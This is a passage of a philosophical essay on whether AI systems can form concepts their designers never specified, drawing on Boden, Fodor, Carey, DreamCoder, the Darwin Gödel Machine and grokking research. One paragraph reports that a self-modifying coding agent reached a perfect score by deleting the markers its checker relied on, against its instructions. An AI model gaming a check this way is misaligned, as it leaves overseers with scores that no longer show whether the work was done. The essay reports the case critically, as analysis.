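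Each point in these design spaces is an architecture with its own hypothesis space, the set of functions it can compute with different weights. The design-space objection is usually about what a single system can think of. If its supporters mean that system's hypothesis space, "design space" has a precise meaning, but the objection then supports only the weak conclusion that training picks one function from that set.

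Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "design space" for something much bigger in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He imagines a map of all possible minds, on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. An AI system is one point on this map, whereas in the design-space objection each system has its own space. Yudkowsky warns against claims about what all minds do or what no mind does. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, he says, such a claim has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. Some universal claims can still be proved. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and the proof holds however many programs we consider. The claim that no program can find a new use for a screwdriver needs a proof of that sort, because a survey of existing programs covers almost none of the possible ones.

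### The complaints

In the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a newcomer who had read only the abstract of Roli and colleagues' paper asked why a learning system would need a list of uses. Another commenter found no clear definition of "agent" in the paper and called it "fog". They also objected to a sentence saying that an algorithm's actions don't come from the "historicity of internal organization". They took this to be an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have in their weights and in the text they are working on.

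The charge of vagueness is partly unfair. Roli and colleagues define an algorithm precisely, as a computational process that can run on a universal Turing machine. They also define a minimal agent as an open physical system, far from equilibrium, that can reproduce itself and determine its own behaviour. One can dislike this definition, but it is specific enough to include some systems and exclude others. I think the newcomer's question of whether a learning system has a predefined ontology at all is more damaging, because they answer that it does have one, but an implicit one.

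A more careful complaint concerns a neighbouring argument. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. The brain is a complex system, they say, and it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems well enough to predict them, so artificial general intelligence is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that "cannot" has two meanings in this argument:

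- **Epistemic Cannot:** nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- **Logical Cannot:** no such method is possible.

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean logical impossibility, and they give the halting problem (deciding whether a program will stop) as an example. But Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only epistemic impossibility. They write that no "known", "existing" or "available" kind of mathematics will do, and they rely on the opinions of leading physicists, including Feynman and Heisenberg, for the claim that nobody will invent a new kind. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He compares their argument to showing that no ladder will reach the moon, without considering rockets. They also say that there are only three types of computable logic, but Rapaport names three more.

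He has a good case, although the lack of an impossibility proof isn't evidence that anyone will succeed, and a practical obstacle can last for centuries. Still, if the obstacle is practical, we should ask what researchers are trying and how far they have got, whereas a logical obstacle would be a reason for them to stop. Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible because it conflicts with known physical laws, but nobody has identified a law that general AI would break.

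*What Is a Machine?* makes a related complaint about the same book. According to the paper's abstract, Landgrebe and Smith assume a very contemporary picture of AI, in which engineers train a model on data and run the resulting algorithm on a modern digital computer. An argument against that kind of system may not apply to other kinds.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects a number of impossibility proofs from the field and sorts them by how they work, with categories such as deduction, trade-offs between goals, and intractability (problems that are solvable in principle but take far too long). A supporter of the design-space objection could try to add a proof, but would first have to decide which statement to prove.

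### Five claims that share a name

At least five different claims are called the design-space objection. Two of them are about functions, and for those I keep the distinction drawn in the discussion of learning theory between representable and reachable functions.

| Claim | What it says | Is it true? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A system's output depends only on its design, its data and other inputs, and any random numbers it uses | Yes, for every program | A program giving different outputs when all of these were the same and the hardware was working |
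| Representation | No setting of the system's parameters computes a certain function | Yes, for some functions, if the model has a fixed size | A setting that computes the named function |
| Reach | Some setting computes the function, but training doesn't find it with the available data and computing power | Often, depending on the training method | A training run that finds the named function within the stated budget |
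| Concept | The system has no concept that its designers lacked | Not as worded; less clear if "designers" includes everyone who produced the training data | A concept that the system uses on new cases and that none of these people had |
| Standard | People outside the system fix what counts as success, and the system can't change it | Yes, for most present systems | A system that replaces its own scoring rule and then works to the new one |

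The dependence claim is nearly a definition of a program. If two identical runs gave different results, engineers would look for a faulty chip or an overlooked input rather than conclude that the program had gone beyond its design. Something similar holds for organisms, since Roli and colleagues say that each organised state of an organism derives causally from earlier ones.

The representation and reach claims are useful only when someone names a function. Every finite system has functions it can't compute, but mathematicians can prove or refute a specific claim, such as that a given model can't compute parity for inputs of any length. The reach claim also needs a training method and a budget. Without a budget, a supporter of the claim can name a harder function whenever the model succeeds, and an opponent can ask for more computing power whenever it fails.

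The concept claim is the one people usually care about, and it is the hardest to state. We might say that a system has a concept if something inside it tracks a category, even in cases unlike those in training, and changes the system's behaviour when researchers alter it. On this test, the claim about designers is false. Engineers who know no Finnish can train a language model that puts Finnish nouns in the right case, and it would be strange if the model had no internal feature that tracked grammatical case. Supporters will answer that Finnish speakers wrote the training text. This is fair, but it replaces the original claim with a wider one, that the system has no concept that was new to everyone involved. To refute the wider claim, researchers would need to find a concept in the system and check that it doesn't appear in earlier literature.

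Jaeger and Roli and colleagues both hold that designers set the standard by which a learning system is judged. Roli and colleagues apply this even when the evaluation function doesn't mention a particular task, as when a robot gets a reward for any coordinated movement. This is a reasonable description of how most training works, but it doesn't follow that the system is confined to its designers' concepts, since a teacher can write the marking scheme for an exam and still receive a proof she has never seen.

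The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose verifier changes along with the rest of the system, looks like a counterexample to the standard claim. A supporter could reply that its designers wrote the rule by which the verifier changes. If a system replaced that rule too, the supporter could point to whatever made it do so. "Fixed from outside" would then mean only that the system's behaviour traces back to its design and inputs, which is the dependence claim again. The standard claim is testable only if its supporters say beforehand how much a system would have to change for itself to refute it.

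### From a truism to a limit

An argument can start from the dependence claim, which nobody disputes, and reach the concept claim in a few steps:

1. Everything the system produces comes from its design and its data.
2. So everything it produces was already in its design and its data.
3. So it produces only what its designers put into it.
4. So it has no concept that its designers lacked.

Each line sounds like a restatement of the line before, but each changes the subject.

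Line 2 replaces a claim about causes with a claim about contents. A program of a few lines can print the digits of π. The program determines the billionth digit, but nobody will find that digit by reading the code, and the programmer may not know it.

Line 3 leaves out the data. If a program averages the readings from a thousand thermometers, its author learns a temperature that she didn't know and didn't write into the program.

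Line 4 assumes that people understand whatever they put in. The engineers with the Finnish text did, in a sense, supply Finnish grammar by copying a lot of files, but they couldn't explain how the cases work.

Roitblat's remark that a network's structure "determines" which representations it can derive is ambiguous. It is true if "determines" means "limits", but false if it means "settles", because networks with the same structure learn different things from different data. A reader may accept the remark in the first sense and end up believing it in the second.

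The sentence "it can only do what its design allows" is true, but people can easily hear it as "it can only do what its designers had in mind". Someone who attacks the second sentence will then hear a defence of the first, even if nobody is being dishonest.

### What the word "implicitly" does

Roli and colleagues' argument depends on a similar hedge. They write that an algorithm can't find properties or relations "that were not (at least implicitly) considered in its original ontology". "Considered" suggests that somebody thought about these properties, but "implicitly" allows that nobody did. Roli and colleagues use the hedge again for the simulated organisms in Avida, which they say may do things an observer finds completely unexpected, but never anything that wasn't implicitly considered in the simulation's premises.

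I can think of three things that "implicitly" might mean here.

"Implicit" might mean *deducible*. In this sense, the planner's new use for the engine block is implicit if it follows from the facts the programmer supplied. This meaning is clear, but it doesn't fit a network that generalises from examples, because the network's conclusions aren't valid deductions from its data.

"Implicit" might mean *expressible*, so that a category is implicit if it corresponds to some combination of inputs. Every category of pictures is then implicit in the pixels, as in the coconut example. The same is true of people. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If we count each one as either firing or not at a given moment, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, or more than 10^300,000. Everything a person will ever see corresponds to patterns in this set, or to sequences of them, so by this standard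 the sight of a smartphone was implicit in the eyes of a medieval peasant. People still form new visual concepts, so having fixed pixels can't be what stops a program from forming them.

"Implicit" might instead mean *traceable*, so that whatever a program arrives at by following its rules was implicit in the rules and the inputs. The paper comes closest to this meaning in its reply about deep networks, where the training scenario is part of what makes the ontology implicit. That scenario presumably includes the data, which may be more text than any designer could read in a lifetime. On this meaning, nothing a program found could count as new, because finding it would show that it was already implicit. The concept claim could not be refuted, but only because it would be the same as the dependence claim.

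Roli and colleagues might say that organisms differ because things matter to them, so a pattern of nerve signals can mean something. That may be true, but then the difference is that organisms have goals, not that they have an open-ended stock of categories, and the argument would no longer depend on the word "implicitly".

The word "implicit" can be defined in a way that makes the claim testable. Before training, supporters and critics could list everything the designers specify, including the form of the inputs, the operations and the scoring rule, and agree on a maximum length for definitions, say one page. A category would then count as implicit if somebody could define it within that length using only what was on the list.

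If a definition can be any length, "coconut" can be defined in terms of pixels by listing every picture that contains a coconut. I doubt anyone could define it in pixels within a page. The best pixel-level definition we have is probably a trained classifier, which consists of millions of numbers that no engineer chose. The one-page limit is arbitrary, and a supporter of the claim might prefer ten, but they need to choose the limit before they see what the system has learned and apply the same limit to people.

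### Does asking for a definition beg the question?

Supporters reply that some possibilities cannot be formally listed. In their view, a critic who won't consider the claim without a formal definition assumes that everything worth discussing has one, which supporters deny. Roli and colleagues say that the vagueness of terms such as "common sense" comes from the subject itself, because what counts as common sense depends on where and when you live. They ask whether a computer with common sense would have to do what people around it find sensible or would develop a computer's version, and what that would mean.

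Critics of AI have long complained of being dismissed as vague. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) describes how Philip Agre tried to reform AI research from within and found that if you question the need for formalisation, people dismiss you as an "obscurantist who prefers things to remain vague".

The defence is partly right. If someone claims that no formal description captures some part of life, it is no use asking them for one. Plenty of useful words have no exact definition, and we can often agree on clear cases of common sense without one.

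But a set can be impossible to list and still be possible to define. For example, Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, contains all the real numbers between 0 and 1. He could prove it because mathematicians can say exactly what a real number is and what a complete list would be. Supporters might reply that the real numbers are a fixed set, whereas the uses of a screwdriver change as people invent new goals and tools. This is true, but a robot that works among those people would also encounter the new goals and tools.

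The defence also leaves the critics' question about programs unanswered. Critics can accept that an organism's possibilities are as open as Roli and colleagues claim and still ask what a program's ontology contains. Roli and colleagues describe that ontology as "precisely defined", so supporters should be able to say whether a given category is in it. If they can't, they haven't shown that programs have the boundary that organisms are supposed to cross.

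*Ontologies in Design* also quotes another of Agre's complaints, that AI researchers use language so elastically that "nothing will seem genuinely new, even if it actually is". Agre was defending critics of AI, but his complaint also applies to a critic who calls every discovery by a program implicit.

Supporters could make their claim testable without a formal definition by naming one success that they would accept as a counterexample. The coconut example should have been ideal for this. But Roli and colleagues treat the robot's success by chance as luck and its success by reasoning as preprogrammed, and they don't describe any success that would count against their claim.

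The claim's proponents could reply that nothing matters to a robot, so nothing it does could count as finding a use. The claim would then be about what we should call the robot's behaviour, and no experiment could test it. But they also write that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", and most readers will take this to mean that a robot with a cork, a rag and some tape won't stop a leak unless someone has told it how. That prediction can be tested without a formal definition of an affordance.

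## Whether a program, or a person, can change the space it searches

Most of these claims assume that a system can't leave the space it starts in. A program that could change its own space would seem to be a counterexample, but an objector can describe the process that makes the change as a search through a larger space, which people also fixed. By the same reasoning, people may be confined too, since they didn't design their own brains either.

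### Exploring and transforming

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, separates two things a creative person can do with a conceptual space, by which she means an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting. Rules define the space, though usually nobody has written them down. Exploring the space means finding out what the rules allow. Transforming it means changing or dropping a rule, which makes ideas possible that the old rules excluded. (She also counts new combinations of familiar ideas as creative, such as William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump.)

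Her main example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that the carbon atoms in every organic molecule form an open string, benzene can't be a ring. Kekulé broke this rule by suggesting that benzene is one, and chemists spent many years exploring the compounds that the new rule allowed.

By this standard, the BACON programs, begun in the 1970s, only explored. They found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in the data the original scientists had used. But the programmers had designed them to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden says one could argue that the real breakthrough was to ask whether mathematics describes such events at all.

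She allows that computers can do more than explore. A program does what its instructions allow, but some of those instructions may change others. In a genetic algorithm, for instance, a program makes random changes to a population of smaller programs, and the best become the parents of the next round. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program bred images this way, with a person picking the parents. It could join two image-making programs or put one inside the other, and the results often looked nothing like their ancestors. The sculptor William Latham allowed only minor changes, such as a new value for a number. He says he could never have imagined the resulting images, but they were still recognisably in his style.

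Boden calls Sims's program "almost too transformational". It couldn't keep to a style, because a large mutation might at any moment spoil what the person had been selecting for. She also admits there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since any rule change, however trivial, allows something the old rules didn't.

### Transformation as a search one level up

Wiggins (2006) tries to make Boden's distinction precise in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. He starts with a universe of every possible concept and adds three sets of rules. R determines which concepts belong to the conceptual space, T determines how a particular creator looks for them, and E determines which ones are valuable.

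A concept can satisfy R even if T never leads to it, much as a function can be representable but not reachable. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a tune in Bach's style at first sight, with a beginner struggling to do it. They share R but have different Ts. A creator can therefore change by adopting new rules for the style or by improving their technique within it.

T can also lead outside R, which Wiggins calls aberration, as when the beginner writes a chord that Bach's style forbids. If the chord sounds good by the standard E, Wiggins suggests loosening R to admit it. If not, he suggests correcting T, the beginner's technique.

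R and T are both written in some language, so a creator can search possible rule sets the same way it searches concepts. Wiggins concludes that transforming a space is just exploring at a higher level.

Suppose chemists had three rules about carbon skeletons, forbidding closed loops, branches and double bonds. Each rule can be kept or dropped, so there are 2³ = 8 rule books. Kekulé's benzene, a ring with alternating double bonds, is impossible under the strictest rule book. Someone who starts there and searches among rule books can reach it in two steps, by dropping the rules against loops and double bonds. But the list of eight rule books is also fixed. None of them describes benzene as chemists do now, with some electrons shared all the way round the ring, because dropping any of the three rules doesn't supply that idea.

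Boden replies to Wiggins that a real difference remains, because exploration keeps all the initial rules while transformation changes some of them. Both descriptions are correct. Dropping the rule against loops changes the space of molecules and is also a move within the space of rule books.

Wiggins adds that a creator must be in some sense aware of its own rules to transform them deliberately. He treats a happy accident as a separate kind of creativity. Access to the rules is arguably easier for a program than for a painter, because a program can read its own code. (If the program is a neural network, reading the weights may not tell it much.)

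Wiggins says less about E, the standard of value. At a minimum, a transformation is worth making if it leads to a new concept that is valuable by the existing E. Kekulé's ring meets this condition, since chemists judged it, like earlier proposals, by whether it explained the data. Wiggins leaves the question of how E might change to future work.

### Does the regress matter?

The objector can now ask who specified the space of rule sets. Wiggins mentions a possible further level, at which a system would search for ways of changing rule sets, but doesn't pursue it. Somebody would have specified that level too, and the same objection would apply to a fourth.

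The top level is indeed always fixed, and with eight rule books this is a severe limit. But suppose the rules are programs in a general-purpose language, and one of them rewrites its own code. A programmer could write an interpreter, a second program that stores the first one's current code as data and carries out its instructions one by one. When the first program rewrites a line, the interpreter's stored data changes but its own code doesn't, and it produces exactly the same output as the first program would if run directly.

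A self-rewriting program therefore can't compute anything that a fixed program couldn't. This also means that a fixed top level needn't exclude any computable function, so adding further levels doesn't expand what the system can represent. The claim that people can do things no computer could is a different objection, about what physics or biology allows, and the regress doesn't support it.

Extra levels can still affect what a system reaches. They may make a good program shorter and easier to find, or they may only add more ways to go wrong. Sims's program had a much larger space than Latham's and was much harder to steer. Something also has to decide which changes to keep, and in both cases a person did this.

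### Hypotheses that nobody has stated

A similar problem arises in probability theory, because updating credences (degrees of belief) on evidence can't add a new hypothesis. If a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 in hypothesis A and 0.4 in B, no credence is left for a hypothesis C that nobody has thought of, and no evidence can raise C's credence above zero.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she considered the two equally likely beforehand, she should now think carelessness 3.2 million times more likely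 than care. But even a careless kitchen would rarely produce five positives, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should do with this thought. One remedy is to reserve some credence from the start for a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the stated hypotheses is true. A new hypothesis then takes its credence from the catch-all. But it is hard to say how much to reserve, and it is hard to say how the evidence should change that amount because "something else" doesn't predict any particular test results. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the catch-all's numbers unspecified, or leave it out of the calculation, and derive only quantities that don't depend on it, such as the ratio of 3.2 million.

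They then add a rule for new hypotheses, which is to keep the ratios among the old ones. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule of this kind and gave it its name. Suppose the reasoner with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 thinks of C and gives it 0.2. The remaining 0.8 goes to A and B in the old proportions:

- A: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- B: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

A was one and a half times as likely as B before, and it still is.

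The inspector can apply this rule to her starting credences and then redo the calculation. If she decides she should have started with a 1% credence in contaminated strips, the two kitchen hypotheses get 49.5% each. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, so her credence in contamination rises to about 98%. Even a starting credence of 0.1% would rise to 86%.

This seems reasonable, but the rule doesn't explain how she came to think of the strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn say their model doesn't include the procedure for deciding to introduce a new theory. The rule also gives no reason why C should get 0.2 and not 0.02.

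Giving a new hypothesis credit for old evidence is also risky. After any series of results, someone can propose a hypothesis that made exactly those results certain. According to *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses standard Bayesian learning's guarantee that a reasoner's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. An endless supply of false hypotheses, each made to fit the data so far, could prevent that agreement. The paper offers a repaired version in which old evidence doesn't favour a new hypothesis. Under that version, the inspector would presumably have to test another dish with strips from a fresh packet.

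The ratio rule also has counterexamples. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives one in which you wonder whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers films in easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you started with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it's difficult. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ratio of your credences in thriller and comedy has changed, but you don't seem to have been irrational.

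Later writers have tried to separate issues that the rule combines. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that we must explain how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how to spread credence over the new set. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is even slightly unsure of their original credences may appear to break the rule, because the new idea can lead them to replace those credences with different ones.

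A disagreement about growth in awareness resembles the one between Boden and Wiggins. Steele and Stefánsson describe such growth as replacing one space of possibilities with another. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the space stays the same and the person learns to draw finer distinctions in it. Her example is someone who has a wrapped book and has never heard of short stories. On her view, the possibility that the book contains short stories was already in the catch-all, but the person couldn't yet tell it apart from the rest.

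Nothing in this debate separates people from machines, since a program can follow any of these rules as easily as an inspector can. The program would need a source of new hypotheses, but the theory doesn't explain where people get theirs either. Solomonoff's learner doesn't need new hypotheses because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start, though no computer can run it in full.

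### Programs that rewrote part of themselves

DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis, Catherine Wong and colleagues (2021), changes the primitives from which it builds programs. It cycles through three phases. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, with a neural network suggesting which pieces to try. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for fragments that its solutions share, rewriting the solutions where necessary to reveal them, and adds the useful ones to its library of primitives. In the other, it trains the network on old tasks and on new ones generated from the library.

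On tasks involving lists of numbers, DreamCoder first built routines for filtering a list and finding the largest number. It used these to build a routine for finding the nth largest number, and used that routine to sort a list. The sorting program is short when written with the learned routines, but so long in the original primitives that the researchers estimated a brute-force search for it would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. In another test, on physics formulas, the system built routines for handling vectors and a template for inverse-square laws.

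The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite was useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) objects that a Gödel machine can never get beyond what follows from the axioms it starts with, since every rewrite needs a proof from them. Such proofs are also very hard to find.

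Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing. They began with a coding agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it read and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads a record of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own software. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it still works, even if it isn't the best. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the real software problems it was tested on, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second set of problems, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions.

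A third case concerns the rules by which programs learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually makes predictions that researchers have defined, such as how much reward it can expect, and corrects them using a hand-written rule. Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a second neural network supply the rule. They also had the agents make extra predictions, without specifying what they should predict. The second network set the targets for these predictions, and the researchers adjusted that network so that the agents it trained earned more reward. The resulting rule did better on a standard set of 57 Atari games than the hand-written rules the researchers compared it with, and it also did well on games that weren't used to discover it.

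| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Its library of routines and the network that guides its search | The starting language, the search method, the supply of tasks and the test for a correct solution |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around the language model | The language model's weights, the test tasks and the procedure for choosing which agents to modify |
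| Oh and colleagues' learning rule | How agents learn, and what some of their predictions are about | The general form of the rule, the method of improving it and the reward |

In each case something stays fixed, as the objector claims, but the fixed part doesn't always limit what the system can represent. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits programs in Python, a general-purpose language, so it could write an equivalent of any program that runs on an ordinary computer. DreamCoder's new routines are abbreviations, so its library helps it find programs it could already represent.

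The standards of success stayed fixed in all three, as Cao and Yang point out for DreamCoder. The case of Oh and colleagues is a little different, because the researchers supplied the final goal, a reward, but the system chose some of the intermediate goals by working out what else was worth predicting to earn that reward.

A fixed standard can still be subverted. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' checking program relied on, although its instructions said to leave them alone. This was certainly not a solution the researchers had in mind, but it wasn't a useful new idea either, because the score no longer measured what they cared about.

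### Does a brain confine a person?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) which implies that people can't enlarge their conceptual space by learning:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and confirm it with evidence.
2. The learner has to state this hypothesis in concepts that they already have.
3. So if the hypothesis is right, the learner could already express the concept.

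Suppose a psychologist shows you some cards and tells you which of them are "zibs". You eventually work out that a zib is any card that is red or square. You have learned what the word means, but to consider that hypothesis you must already have been able to think "red or square". Fodor concluded that people can't learn their basic concepts and that these must be innate, with experience only triggering them. Most words seem to have no definition in simpler terms, so he thought a great many concepts were basic. Critics have long objected that this would make even the concept of a carburettor innate.

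This is very close to the argument Roli and colleagues make about programs and Bayesian updating. Anyone who accepts it for programs needs to explain why it doesn't apply to people, with a reason that wouldn't also exempt programs.

One reply to Fodor is that learning a concept needn't involve stating a hypothesis. A child who sees a lot of dogs may get better at recognising them through small changes in the brain, without considering a definition of "dog". But a neural network also learns through small changes, and doesn't have to state or consider the functions in its hypothesis space. Someone who has forgotten the code to a four-dial lock doesn't know it merely because it's one of the 10,000 possible combinations. Similarly, a function can be in a learner's hypothesis space without the learner having the corresponding concept.

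Another reply is that the brain's architecture isn't fixed, because it grows new connections throughout life. But engineers can also write programs that add units and connections to a network during training. In both cases, rules determine when something new grows.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey gives the most detailed reply, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). On her account, infants have two systems that deal with quantity. One tracks individual objects, up to about three, and the other represents larger quantities only approximately, so neither can represent exactly seven.

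Children then learn to recite "one, two, three, four", at first as little more than a rhyme. If you ask a child at this stage for two toys, you may get a handful. She learns what "one" means, and then, often after several months, "two" and later "three". Some time after that, she works out how the whole list functions and can count out any number of toys for which she knows the word. Carey says the child has noticed that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it. Carey calls this process bootstrapping, because the child first learns the symbols and their order, and only later what they mean.

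Fodor's supporters answer that a child can't notice this parallel unless she can already think "one more" and "the next word". Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield (2006) raised the further problem that a child's experience with the first few numbers also fits a system that starts over after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve, so something else must lead her to the ordinary numbers.

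Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2012) turned Carey's account into a computer program. They gave it primitives, including ones for recognising sets of one, two or three things, combining sets, and moving to the next word in the list, as well as recursion (the ability of a rule to use itself). The program built rules from these and tested them on examples of number words paired with sets, giving more weight to simpler rules. It learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then a rule for the whole list. It could also represent counting systems that start over, but it settled on the ordinary one.

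Carey's reply can therefore be made for machines too. By Fodor's standard, the program never left its space, because its primitives could express the final rule from the beginning, but he would say the same about the child. Someone who thinks the child acquired a new concept can't deny that the program did just because the concept was expressible beforehand. They could correctly point out that people chose the program's primitives and examples, but evolution supplied the child's primitives and adults supplied the rhyme.

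### Other people, instruments and bodies

People may escape the limits of a single brain with help from outside it. Hardly anyone invents a number system, and a child who learns to count uses a list of number words that took many generations to develop. Programs can also use what others have produced. Language models learn from human writing, and the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine build on earlier agents in its archive.

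Hegelich and colleagues claim that a system whose description, rules and starting state are all fixed can't generate a history with irreducible new information, and neither can any finite group of such systems. They think this covers physical systems in general, so it would apply to people too. Suppose you can describe a closed, deterministic system completely in a million bits. To work out everything it does in its first billion steps, you need only those bits, the number of steps, which takes about 30 more bits, and a short program to run the description. So the system couldn't print the results of ten million coin tosses that somebody made elsewhere, except by an extraordinary coincidence.

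The limit disappears once the system receives data from the outside world. A camera can deliver more than a million bits a second. Hegelich and colleagues stress the need for a lasting external memory, but by this arithmetic such a memory doesn't lift the limit if nothing outside the system writes to it, because it is then part of the system. New information isn't the same as a new idea, though, since the coin tosses contain plenty of information and no ideas.

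Instruments also extend what people can find out. Our eyes don't detect radio waves, but a radio telescope converts them into a picture we can see, without giving us a new sense. Engineers can convert radio waves into numbers for a program in much the same way.

Boden attributes a stronger version of this point to Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani. They accept that a program might evolve a better eye from a poor one, but they say it could never evolve the first eye, because programmers decide in advance what kinds of data it can receive. In biology, a mutation can make a body sensitive to light for the first time, so that light which had always fallen on the organism starts to matter to it.

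She replies by citing an experiment at the University of Sussex, where researchers used a genetic algorithm to evolve circuits that would produce a regular oscillation. They used real electronic components instead of a simulation. One circuit turned out to be a crude radio receiver that picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. It worked partly because circuit boards can act as aerials, which the researchers hadn't considered. It also depended on the order in which they had set some switches, and on a soldering iron left plugged in on a nearby bench.

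So a machine can acquire a new sense that nobody designed, if the search can use its physical parts. Most computers can't do this because engineers take care to keep outside objects, such as soldering irons, from affecting how they work. Boden concedes that the Sussex result was an accident, and she doubts that anyone could reliably plan another. People build new instruments on purpose, from a theory of what they might detect, and an evolved circuit is no evidence that a machine can do that.

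Roli and colleagues argue that an organism's body gives it goals of its own. Present programs don't get goals this way, since none of them has to find its own food. But as with the engineer who opens coconuts for a living, the source of a goal doesn't explain how anyone thinks of a new way to reach it.

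## Concepts and uses that no designer specified

Some machines have found methods and uses that nobody gave them. These cases are the best test of the claim that a system has only the concepts its designers put in. Researchers can check whether anybody specified the concept, and sometimes whether it was new to people in general. They can't use these cases to test whether a system ever leaves its hypothesis space, since whatever a trained network computes was representable from the start.

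### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with their answers, and tested it on the rest.

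The network soon memorised the sums it had seen but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues then studied the weights and found that the network was doing trigonometry:

1. It turns each number n into an angle, n × k/113 of a full turn for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
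2. It combines the two angles x and y using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and c's own angle. This is largest when the two angles coincide, which happens only for the right answer.

When k = 14, for example, 100 becomes 44/113 of a turn and 20 becomes 54/113, ignoring whole turns. These add up to 98/113. The number 7 also becomes 98/113, so it gets the top score.

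With a single k, some wrong answer is always only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6.

The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. A formula containing only the cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

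The designers had chosen the task, the architecture and a training method that penalises large weights, without which the network didn't generalise. They hadn't specified that the network should represent numbers as angles. If doing so counts as having a concept, then the claim that a system has only the concepts its designers specified is false here. The architecture could certainly represent the method the network learned. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a simpler network for which suitable weights can be worked out on paper, using trigonometric functions.

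The designers supplied a table of sums, and the network found a circle in it. An objector's best reply is that the task already contained the idea, because going round a clock is going round a circle, and mathematicians had described circles with sines and cosines long before anyone built a neural network. This is a good reason not to call the result a new concept for humanity, but it doesn't show that the designers specified it.

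Zhong and colleagues later found, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), that transformers learn this task in one of two ways. The "Clock" algorithm resembles the way people read a clock, while the "Pizza" algorithm is unfamiliar but interpretable. The Pizza algorithm is closer to what the objector asks for, although it solves a problem that people could already solve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies such solutions, in which case the two may be variants of one method.

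### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero is a harder case for the objector, because some of its ideas surprised people even after centuries of chess study. It learned by playing against itself, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network came to encode many chess concepts that people already had but nobody had programmed into it.

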